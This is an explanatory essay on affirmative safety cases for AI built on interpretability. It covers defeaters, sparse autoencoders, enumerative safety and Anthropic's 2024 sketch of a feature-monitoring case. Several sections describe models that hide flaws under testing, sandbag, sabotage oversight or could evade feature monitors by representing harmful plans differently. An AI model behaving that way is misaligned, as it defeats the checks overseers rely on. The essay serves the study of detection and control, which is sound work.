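# Arguing that an AI model is safe from its internals: the completeness and reliability such a case would need

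## Safety cases, features and the limits of testing behaviour

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to write them for their most capable models. In an *affirmative* safety case, the developer must give positive reasons to believe the system is safe, and cannot rely on the absence of known failures. Since 2022, some researchers have proposed looking for those reasons inside the model, by examining the numbers it computes while producing an answer as well as the answer itself. This inspection supports a claim of safety only if it misses nothing that matters (completeness) and its readings mean what the inspectors think they mean (reliability).

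### What a safety case contains

The usual definition of a safety case comes from Britain's Defence Standard 00-056, quoted in the Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). Under this definition, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" in one stated use and setting.

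Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. A plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale in England caught fire in 1957, and Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that accident. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. The present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, requires a safety case under every site licence it grants under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), it tells its inspectors to expect a case that is "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose".

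Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, applied the idea to AI. On their account, the reader of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until given a convincing argument that it is safe. The argument also has to be about outcomes rather than process, because a developer could truthfully say "We tested the model with the best available methods" about a dangerous model. They sketch an example case whose objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million per year. Nobody can confirm a figure like that by running the system and counting accidents, so a developer would have to support it mostly by argument.

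A common notation splits the case into claims (statements about the system or its surroundings), evidence (test results, analyses, records) and arguments (the inferences that lead from evidence to claims, or from smaller claims to larger ones). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth element, the *defeater*, which is a reason to doubt some part of the case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference drawn from the evidence, even if the evidence itself is sound. In one of the paper's examples, a company claims it can take a dangerous AI system offline quickly, and its evidence is a successful drill. But staff might not follow the same protocol under real pressure, in which case the drill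 doesn't establish the claim, even though it happened as reported.

Writers of a safety case look for defeaters and answer the ones they can. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters, some still open, and treats an open defeater as a sign that the case needs more evidence, which does not by itself predict failure. Small doubts about the parts of a case add up. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. This calculation assumes that the components are independent, and a case with several separate lines of support for the same claim would justify more confidence in its conclusion.

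A finished safety case can also be wrong. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that 40% of the risks in that case, including the fatal one, had not been properly resolved. He also found that people writing military safety cases tended to argue that a platform was safe when they should have asked what could make it unsafe. An inspector who searches a model for reassuring signs would make the same mistake.

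### Why a clean test record is not enough

When a developer tests an AI system and sees no failure, the result shows only that the search found nothing. An explanation of why the system will not fail is a claim about the system itself, and it should remain true when nobody is testing. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Test flights are one of many parts of the argument that an aircraft is safe. They complain that safety cases for AI have so far relied on the developer's failure to find anything wrong at release.

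AI compares less favourably with aircraft than it may seem. Aircraft designers chose each part and can say what it is for, whereas an automatic training process sets the billions of numerical *weights* in a language model, and the developer then has to find out what it produced. Decisions about training still count as evidence, as Feakins and colleagues insist, but the developer can't determine from them which of several possible models training produced.

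Testing can't always tell them either. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, put the reason formally. Let $\theta$ stand for the way a model would behave in every possible interaction, and let $P_\theta(D)$ be the probability that a given set of tests produces the record $D$. Two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are equivalent under those tests if

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every possible record } D.$$

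Any set of tests is finite, so two models can satisfy this equation and still behave differently on inputs outside the set. If one of them has a flaw that appears only on those inputs, its test results are identical to those of a sound model, and no scoring rule applied to the results can distinguish the two. The problem gets worse when a model's behaviour depends on a cue that correlates with testing (current models can sometimes recognise a test), because the flaw can then go undetected even if it affects questions very similar to the ones testers ask.

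As a made-up example, suppose that before any tests a developer thinks a new model is 90% likely to be sound, 8% likely to have an open flaw that the tests would certainly catch, and 2% likely to have a concealed flaw that the tests would miss. If the model passes every test, this rules out an open flaw and raises the chance that the model is sound to 90/92, or about 98%. But the odds of a sound model against one with a concealed flaw remain 45 to 1, and the chance of a concealed flaw rises slightly, from 2% to 2.2%. More tests of the same kind would not change these results.

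Santos-Grueiro likewise concludes that good behaviour under test is necessary but insufficient evidence. To show that the problem can occur in practice, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, using only ordinary supervised training, so that it complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation but behaved differently when the same intent was only implicit. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish a model that will stay well behaved after an update from one whose latent misbehaviour the update will trigger.

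These results show that models can have concealed flaws that tests alone would not expose, but not how often normal training produces such models. A developer who thinks it almost never does can accept testing as sufficient without contradiction, but must have some reason for thinking so other than the test record.

If two models of the same design respond differently to any input, their weights differ, so the difference is present in files the developer can inspect. Santos-Grueiro also concludes that verification would need information beyond inputs and outputs. How much a safety case needs that information depends on its argument. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument: that the system is unable to do serious harm, that outside controls would stop it, and that it could do harm but can be trusted not to. A case that relies on trust requires a thorough understanding of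 the model, while one that relies on outside controls can succeed with much less.

### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or word fragment. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model that researchers often use, the main list at each layer has 512 entries. One can treat this list as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space of 512 dimensions.

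A single entry in such a list (a *neuron*) is often hard to interpret, because it may respond to several unrelated things. Much of the field therefore works with *features*, which are directions in activation space that are each supposed to represent one concept, such as "this text is in French". A feature's direction can involve many neurons. On this view, the activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present.

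A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than that has to let some of them overlap, which is called *superposition*. Reading along one feature's direction then also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active, which researchers call interference. Superposition works tolerably well if most features are absent most of the time, because overlapping features are then seldom active together.

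### How a sparse autoencoder works

The inspector has the activations and doesn't know the feature directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that estimates them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a version simple enough to write out in full. It takes an activation $x$ and computes a list of feature readings $c$:

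$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

Here $M$ is a table of numbers whose rows are the learned feature directions $f_i$, $b$ is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The rows of $M$ together form the *dictionary*. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from the readings:

$$\hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make the following loss small over millions of activations:

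$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the readings, which penalises the autoencoder for each feature it uses, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\alpha$ is large, the autoencoder explains each activation with few features and reconstructs it less exactly. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts, meaning or safety. Researchers hope that the sparse description with the lowest loss is the one the model itself uses, and they label the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them.

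*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three features in a two-dimensional space, with their directions 120 degrees apart. As a toy example, call them French, dogs and law, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and suppose an autoencoder has learned exactly these three, with all offsets at zero. Suppose also that the model has a concept of deceit, with direction (0, 1), that is missing from the autoencoder's dictionary.

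| What is present in the model | Activation | Readings (French, dogs, law) | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French at strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| French and dogs at 1 each | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| All three at 1 each | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| French at 2, deceit at 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.25 |

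French alone is recovered perfectly. The dot products of (2, 0) with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU removes the negative interference. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. When French and dogs are both present, each is recovered at half its true strength. When all three concepts are present, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so the reading shows no concepts even though the reconstruction error is exactly zero. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder could do better, because the information is gone from that layer. In the row with deceit, the reconstruction accounts for 4/4.25, or about 94%, of the activation's squared length, and the missing 6% is the entire deceit component.

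### Probes, interventions and model organisms

An inspector who already knows what to look for can train a *probe* instead of a dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input and learns from labelled examples to predict one chosen property. It cannot reveal properties the inspector did not think to look for, and its failure does not show that the chosen property is absent. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension, one pushing the activation up and the other pushing it down. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare, while the best linear probe never explains more than half of the variation in either.

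Probes and dictionaries can show that information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers test this by changing the model's activations as it runs. In *ablation* they remove a feature, and in *steering* they raise or lower it. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that was active on apostrophes, the model's score for "s" as the next piece of text fell more than its score for any other. This is what one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's".

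Testing a whole inspection method differs from testing one feature because nobody knows what the method should find in an ordinary model. Researchers can get around this by building a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as Santos-Grueiro's altered Llama, and checking whether the method finds the flaw. With enough model organisms, they can estimate the method's *miss rate*, the share of flawed models it passes as clean. However, planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those that arise on their own.

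### Four levels of completeness

In the simplest safety case based on a model's internals, the claim is that the model is not, for example, deceiving its users. The evidence is that no feature for deceit is active, and the inference is that one would be active if the model were deceiving them. If the dictionary of features is incomplete, a critic has an undercutting defeater, because the inference may fail even if the evidence is accurate. Completeness can mean four things, each of which can hold without the others.

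- *Concepts listed.* The dictionary has an entry for every concept in the model that bears on the safety claim.
- *Activations reconstructed.* The dictionary's features add up to the model's actual activations, and whatever is left over is too small or too irrelevant to affect the claim.
- *Computation explained.* The features, and the connections between them, account for how the model gets from input to output, including what it would do if the input or an internal value were different.
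- *Situations covered.* The list, the reconstruction and the explanation hold for all the inputs the model will meet in use, as well as for those the inspectors tried.

Reconstruction is the easiest of these to measure, but the toy example shows that a good score doesn't mean the important concepts were captured. A score of 94 per cent occurred alongside a total miss of the one concept that mattered, and a perfect score occurred alongside three misses at once. Interpretability researchers call the unexplained remainder in real models "dark matter". Shi and colleagues also point out that replacing a model's activations with their reconstruction can preserve its behaviour even when the reconstruction gets the original computation wrong.

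Inspecting a model's internals runs into the same problem of covering situations that it was meant to avoid. Inspectors have access to all the weights, but they learn and label features from activations, which they can record only on a finite set of inputs. Average performance on those inputs is a poor guide to the rest. In the example of two features sharing one dimension, if each feature is present independently on 1% of inputs, the ReLU decoder scores about 0.99 out of 1. Yet it always reports both features as absent when both are present, which happens on one input in ten thousand. Such a decoder would be excellent for most research purposes, but a safety case may concern exactly those rare inputs.

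### Four tests of reliability

If a feature is unreliable, the critic has an undermining defeater, which is a reason to doubt the evidence itself. A feature is reliable to the degree that it is active when, and only when, the thing its label names is present. Four tests help assess this reliability.

- *Correct label.* On known examples, the feature is active where the named thing occurs and inactive where it does not.
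- *Same result on retraining.* A new dictionary, trained on the same model from a different random starting point, contains the same feature.
- *Causal role.* Ablating or steering the feature changes the model's behaviour in the way the label predicts.
- *Transfer to new situations.* The label and the causal role still hold on inputs unlike the ones that researchers used to find and name the feature.

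Cunningham and colleagues found that the apostrophe feature was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, because other features covered contexts such as "don't" and "we'll". Someone using it to find apostrophes would get no false alarms but would miss many apostrophes, and in a safety case misses are the dangerous error. The feature labels were also rough in general. The team had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict where the feature would be active. For the first five features in one dictionary, the correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. These were early results on very small models, so they are more useful for deciding what to check than for judging the best current dictionaries.

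Passing such checks can also be weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the model's own features. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers constrained sparse autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from a random start. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so the retraining and transfer tests are still needed even when a sparse autoencoder scores well.

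## The 2022 proposal to list every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of using a full list of a model's features to argue that the model is safe. Most of the paper is about very small networks trained on artificial data, and the safety argument takes up only a few paragraphs near the end. The team, mostly at the AI developer Anthropic, wanted reason to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They thought the most promising way to get it was to identify every feature in the model and check them all. Researchers call this *enumerative safety*, a term that already appears in the paper's author contributions. Cunningham and colleagues called it an "ambitious dream" and hoped their sparse autoencoders would be a step towards it.

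### From every input to every feature

Chris Olah, a member of the 2022 team, restated the aim in an informal essay, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Olah wanted to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie", and a claim of this kind covers every possible input:

$$\text{for every input } x:\ \text{the model does not deliberately deceive anyone when given } x.$$

Results in machine learning are usually averages over some set of inputs, but this claim is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any the developer has tried. Nobody could check the inputs one at a time, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments could receive about $10^{4699}$ different texts of just 1,000 fragments. But all of these texts pass through the same weights and, on this view, the same features. A list of features is finite, so inspectors could in principle check every entry. If the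 list is complete, their check covers, in some sense, everything the model can do. Unlike a probe, it would also cover dangers nobody had thought of.

Olah argued for listing every feature, rather than looking only for deceit, because people who search a network for one particular thing tend to find it whether or not it is there. For example, some image-recognition networks have a dog-head feature in one layer but only features for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before it. A probe trained on the earlier layer will still predict dog heads very accurately, so its designer may wrongly conclude that the layer has a dog-head feature.

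Olah called the idea "vague" and "highly speculative", said there was a significant chance it would not work, and admitted that it was unclear how to define a "deliberate" failure. The proposal was a direction for research, and nobody has yet written a safety case of this kind.

### Four premises

Neither text sets out the argument in steps, but the argument needs at least four premises. A *circuit* here is a group of features and the weights that connect them.

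1. *The model computes with features.* If it also computes in some other way, even a complete list of features leaves out part of the computation, and deceit could come from that part.
2. *Inspectors can find all the features.* If they can't, a dangerous one may be among those they missed.
3. *Inspectors can understand each feature.* If some entries have no label, or a wrong one, nobody can say whether they are safe.
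4. *Dangerous behaviour needs a feature or circuit that inspectors would recognise as dangerous.* If it can arise from parts that all look harmless, a dangerous model could pass a perfect inspection.

Elhage and colleagues argued mainly for the first premise. They divided it into *decomposability* (activations break down into features that people can understand independently) and *linearity* (each feature has its own direction). Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, and if a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step.

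They also described a possible exception. A network could pack two numbers, 0.37 and 0.62, into one by rounding the first down to 0.3 and writing the digits of the second after it, which gives 0.362. This number holds most of the information in both, but no direction stands for the second number alone. The team thought networks would rarely store information this way, because they would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them. They conceded that interpretability would be in serious trouble if a network learned to do complex computation on the numbers without unpacking them.

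The third premise doesn't follow from the first. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they said this was slightly circular. They didn't require that people be able to understand the property, because an AI system that predicts how proteins fold might discover an important chemical structure that no chemist knows. A complete list of features, defined this way, could therefore contain entries that nobody can label.

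They qualified the fourth premise in a footnote. A model that represents the world has to represent the bad things in it. It could hardly summarise a detective novel, for instance, without some representation of lying. So instead of the claim that a model has no features for deceptive behaviour, they suggested a subtler one, that such features take no part in certain circuits. Inspectors would then have to check circuits as well as features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues later reported features for deception and power-seeking in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and warned that the mere existence of such features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is.

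### What superposition has to do with it

If every feature had its own neuron, inspectors could list the features by listing the neurons. Some networks may come close to this, but superposition generally rules it out, because the network has more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues argued that listing the features and undoing superposition are the same problem. Inspectors can get the list from a network without superposition, and if they already have the list, they can undo superposition using *compressed sensing*, a branch of mathematics about recovering many numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero.

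Suppose a layer represents $n$ features with strengths $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and the columns of a table $W$ are their directions. The activation is $h = Wf$, which has only $m$ entries, with $m$ smaller than $n$. Many different lists of strengths would produce the same activation. One standard method, in a version where strengths can't be negative, chooses the list with the smallest total:

$$\min_{f} \sum_i f_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wf = h,\ f_i \ge 0.$$

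In the earlier toy example, the sparse autoencoder measured French and dogs at half their true strength when both were present at strength 1. Compressed sensing recovers the correct strengths. Equal amounts of French, dogs and law cancel out, so the strengths that fit the activation are (1, 1, 0) plus any equal amount of all three, and the smallest of these is (1, 1, 0).

However, the method depends on a complete list. In another row of the example, French was present at 2 and deceit, which was not in the dictionary, at 0.5. The smallest combination of listed concepts that fits this activation is French at 2.29 and dogs at 0.58. The reconstruction is now perfect, but the inspector still misses deceit and sees dogs, which is absent. Adding deceit to the list, with its direction (0, 1), fixes this case but breaks the previous one. French and dogs now come out as French at 0.5 and deceit at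 0.87, because four directions are too many for two dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues cite a result that recovering $k$ active features out of $n$ takes a number of dimensions that grows like $k \log(n/k)$. For 100 active features out of a million, this is about 920, times a constant. But Shi and colleagues note that a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in $k$, or roughly 10,000 here, again ignoring constants.

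The step from a complete list to an unfolded network is sound when few features are active at once and the space is large enough, but getting the list is the hard part. One way is to train models without superposition, which is easy with toy models but would probably make a large model perform much worse. Another is to train an ordinary model and look for the directions afterwards, as sparse autoencoders do. A third is to reduce superposition in training and then look for the directions that remain. To find the directions in an ordinary model, the 2022 team expected to have to break down a table of millions of neurons by billions of word fragments, perhaps into a thousand times more features than neurons, without knowing in advance how many features to look for.

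As a shortcut, they also considered listing only the small set of features active on a narrow range of text, where those features may barely overlap. But a collection of such local lists would probably leave out some inputs, especially kinds that were absent from the training data.

### Half a trillion pairs

Inspectors with a complete and correctly labelled list of one million features could check each one, but harm may come from features acting together. For example, a model might have one feature for "this statement is false", one for "the reader is likely to believe this" and one for "write confidently". An honest model could use all three to correct a misconception or write convincing dialogue, so inspectors would need to check whether the first two together switch on the third when the model is giving advice.

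A million features form about 500 billion pairs, which would take an inspector almost 16,000 years to check at one pair per second. They also form about 170 quadrillion groups of three. The point of listing features was to avoid an impossibly long list of inputs, but the list of feature combinations is also far too long to check.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues that individual features don't show whether a system is dangerous. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns. The paper compares features to atoms, whose individual danger is a poor guide to the danger of the molecules they form. Developers also can't simply remove every feature that a dangerous ability draws on. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, probably draws on features for the date, its location and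 what its users need, and without those features it would be a worse assistant.

Even the features active at a single moment may be ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues mention the *binding problem* from neuroscience. A picture of a red triangle and a blue square contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue triangle and a red square. Similarly, "the lawyer misled the client" and "the client misled the lawyer" contain the same concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argued in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that the search for features is incomplete without an account of how networks combine them to represent such relations.

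Olah partly answers this in his essay, although he was responding to the worry that there are too many features, not to the problem of pairs specifically. Features seem to come in families. Image-recognition networks have sets of similar features that differ only in orientation, size or hue, and the weights between two such families follow the same pattern. In language models, Olah's colleagues had found neurons that each seemed to respond to a particular word fragment in a particular language. Olah compared such a network to a large database, which people can understand despite its size because its entries are organised. The weights might also show which features belong together, since related features should have stronger connections.

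This kind of organisation makes the numbers manageable. If the million features formed 1,000 families of 1,000, there would be only 499,500 pairs of families. If each feature had strong connections to only 100 others, there would be at most 100 million connected pairs, which a computer could check. But inspectors would have to assume that every member of a family behaves like the rest, and a safety case has to cover the exceptions. Olah's evidence also came mostly from image networks, because superposition had made it much harder to find such structure in language models.

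### Smith's critique

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, examined the assumptions behind this plan in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith distinguishes the *weak* linear representation hypothesis, that some of the features a network uses are represented as directions, from the *strong* one, that all of them are. Researchers have found directions for many concepts, which is good evidence for the weak version. But a plan to check everything depends on the strong version, and also on each direction standing for a single concept that people can understand. Smith calls these two assumptions together the strong feature hypothesis. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

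Smith doubts that a larger catalogue is always better. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three colours (red, blue, green) and three shapes (circle, triangle, square). It has six true features, but a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity may learn nine, one for each combination. The training loss described earlier favours this outcome. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has length 1, the six-feature dictionary describes a red circle with two readings of 1, for a total of 2. The nine-feature dictionary uses a single reading of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the nine-feature one has a smaller sparsity penalty.

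The nine entries would all have accurate labels, but they would not show that the model treats colour and shape separately. If the training data contained no green squares, the autoencoder would learn only the other eight entries, even though the model could represent a green square. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could learn one entry for every example in its training data, which would catalogue the data perfectly without explaining anything about the model.

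Other features may have no meaning outside the computation. Many computer programs repeat a step a set number of times and use a variable to count the repetitions. The counter has a definite role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had a feature like this, inspectors who labelled features by looking at the text that activates them might see no pattern. They would have to understand the procedure before they could say what the feature was for.

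Smith's last objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls this *tacit* representation. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because its search through many possible continuations favored that move. The program must record its choice somewhere, but it may not store the reason anywhere. Similarly, bacteria behave in many ways as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but nothing inside a bacterium represents that goal. If a model's deceit were tacit, inspectors could read every feature correctly and still miss it.

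### Which premises survive

The strong form of the linearity claim has not held up. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which need two dimensions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list further exceptions, such as spirals for numbers in addition problems, along with a longer list of concepts for which researchers did find directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These exceptions don't contradict the weak version, that some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is very hard to falsify, and it can't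 support a claim about all features.

Researchers can also fail to find a direction because they are looking for the wrong feature. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, probes on a small network trained on the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers probed for "my piece" versus "your piece" instead, accuracy rose to 99%.

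Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the circles can be consistent with linearity. Linearity, as Olah defined it, requires that the representations of two features add up when both are present, and that a feature's representation gets longer but otherwise stays the same when the feature is stronger. Circles can satisfy both conditions, since neither requires a feature to be one-dimensional. If representations turned out to violate these conditions, Olah wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board". Some later work supports this defence. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains much of the complicated geometry as a linear sum of correlated features, with a possible exception for features that encode values such as coordinates. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) notes that a single point on a curve,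 such as Monday, can still be linearly separable.

This defence preserves most of the first premise, but it makes the list harder to write. A circle contains infinitely many directions, as Olah noted, and none of them is special. An inspector would have to list the whole circle as one item, but a standard sparse autoencoder can only represent it as a handful of separate directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. This is enough for much research, but anyone making a safety case would also need to know what happens where the approximation fails.

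Nobody has refuted the second premise or knows how to confirm it. A model's size doesn't usefully limit the length of the list. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout has to recover each one. Many features are also extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues observed that language models had information about several members of the team, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million word fragments of text. Olah later suggested that most features may be so rare that no practical method will find them, and researchers have measured gaps in the dictionaries built for large models. In *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai* (2025), Neel Nanda asks how anyone who found no circuit for deception would know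 that they hadn't just missed it. Enumerative safety was meant to answer that question, but it can't without a test for whether the list is complete.

The third premise is weaker. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", partly because saying that a model understands a concept through a feature for that concept doesn't explain how the feature does it. Smith finds a reduced version easier to defend, in which directions are the model's main internal format but need not mean anything to people. A complete list of such directions could still include entries that inspectors can't judge. Inspectors might come to understand some of these, such as a counter, from their role in a circuit, but they would need to understand the circuit as well as have the list.

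The fourth premise has the least support. Smith's examples of tacit knowledge are a chess program and a bacterium, not language models, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The objection therefore shows only that the premise could be false. A narrow version of the premise also has some merit. A model that deliberately deceived someone would presumably have to keep track of what is true and what that person believes, and researchers have found directions for truthfulness in several models. But an honest model needs the same information to correct someone's mistake, so inspectors would still have to show how the model uses it in every circuit where it appears. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2023 essay offers a method for doing this.

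Smith thinks these objections matter much less to someone looking for examples of worrying behaviour than to someone who wants an exhaustive guarantee. A partial list with some labels missing can still lead inspectors to a real problem.

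## Anthropic's 2024 sketch of a safety case based on monitoring features

In November 2024, Roger Grosse published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. One sketch shows how a developer might argue that a model is safe by monitoring its features while it works. Inspectors would only have to find enough of the dangerous features that the model could not sabotage anything without activating at least one of them, whereas the 2022 proposal would have required them to list every feature in the model and judge each one.

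"ASL-4" stands for AI Safety Level 4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, sorted AI systems into levels of risk and attached commitments to each level, some of them in the form of affirmative safety cases. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* lists signs of an ASL-4 model, including a risk of catastrophic misuse (in cyberattacks or biological weapons, for example), the ability to replicate itself in the outside world, and the ability to do AI research on its own. The developer of a weaker model can argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe. That argument may not be available for an ASL-4 model, which may also be able to interfere with its own safety tests.

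Grosse wrote the sketch in the voice of a future developer, and its experiments are hypothetical. It was not company policy, and it concludes that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". A year later, Anthropic staff assessed real models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) and judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible.

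### The threats and the claims

A month before the sketches came out, Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) introduced sabotage as a new kind of risk, from models able to mislead their users or subvert the systems that oversee them. Grosse co-wrote the underlying paper. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Safeguarding the future* lists the four abilities the paper covers: steering people towards bad decisions without looking suspicious, inserting subtle bugs into code over time, hiding dangerous abilities during testing (*sandbagging*), and manipulating the systems that monitor the model.

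The sketch answers these threats with two main claims, and both rely on the features keeping their meaning. In simplified form, the argument looks like this:

- **The monitoring claim.** The model cannot sabotage an organisation or undermine oversight without setting off the feature monitor and a detailed analysis of the session.
  - Inspectors have found features that are active when a model plans or carries out sabotage.
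  - The developer monitors these features whenever anyone uses the model, and acts if they become active.
  - In model organisms trained to do harm, deactivating these features stopped the harm.
- **The testing claim.** The model cannot adjust its apparent abilities or motives to whether it is being tested without being caught.
  - The developer steered the model towards believing that it was in a test, or that nobody was watching, and compared its behaviour.
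- **The claim that the features keep their meaning.** A feature that indicated harmful intent when inspectors found it still does.
  - The developer never used the monitored features in training.
  - The model cannot work out for itself how to keep them inactive.

One reader pointed out that the argument should state two further claims it relies on. People who analyse a flagged session must be able to recognise serious misbehaviour, and they must stop it before it does harm. If a model can copy a company's secrets in a minute and the analysis takes a day, even a perfect detector won't prevent the theft.

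### Monitoring, steering and the ban on training

To find the features, the developer trains a sparse autoencoder or something similar and searches its dictionary for entries associated with deception, malign planning and harmful intent, perhaps using labels written by a language model. The developer can also note which entries become active "when the model is instructed or perturbed to be misaligned".

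A feature of *high concern*, such as one representing the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in a well-behaved model. If such features are active more than a handful of times in deployment, inside or outside the company, the developer discontinues the model and goes back to a weaker one. A feature of *medium concern* is a problem only in some contexts. For instance, a model has good reason to represent deception when a user asks it to play a shady car salesman, so an alarm from a deception feature is only a reason to look at the session more closely.

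The steering experiment is meant to expose a model that behaves well only for testers. The hypothetical developer steers "truth-related" features until the model is confident that it is in a test, or confident that it is in unmonitored use. A change in behaviour would expose such a model, but no change could mean either that the model behaves the same way everywhere or that the steering failed to change what it believes. One reader doubted that inspectors could isolate the right features, because a model's representation of what it believes is hard to separate from that of what other people believe. The reader also doubted that activating a truth feature while the model reads "I am not being monitored" would be enough to convince it.

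Later experiments have given the idea some support. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that steering with sparse autoencoder features related to evaluation can partially uncover sandbagging. For *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to write type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector to the model's activations made it act during evaluation as though it were deployed. The researchers could tell the steering had worked because they had trained the difference in behaviour themselves, but a developer with an ordinary new model wouldn't know what its unobserved behaviour should look like.

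The ban on training helps keep the monitor reliable. If training penalised the model whenever the harmful-intent feature was active, the model could avoid the penalty by giving up harmful plans or by representing them differently, and the developer couldn't tell which had happened. One reader strongly approved of the ban but noted that it is hard to follow completely. The developer would also have to avoid using the readings to decide what to train on next.

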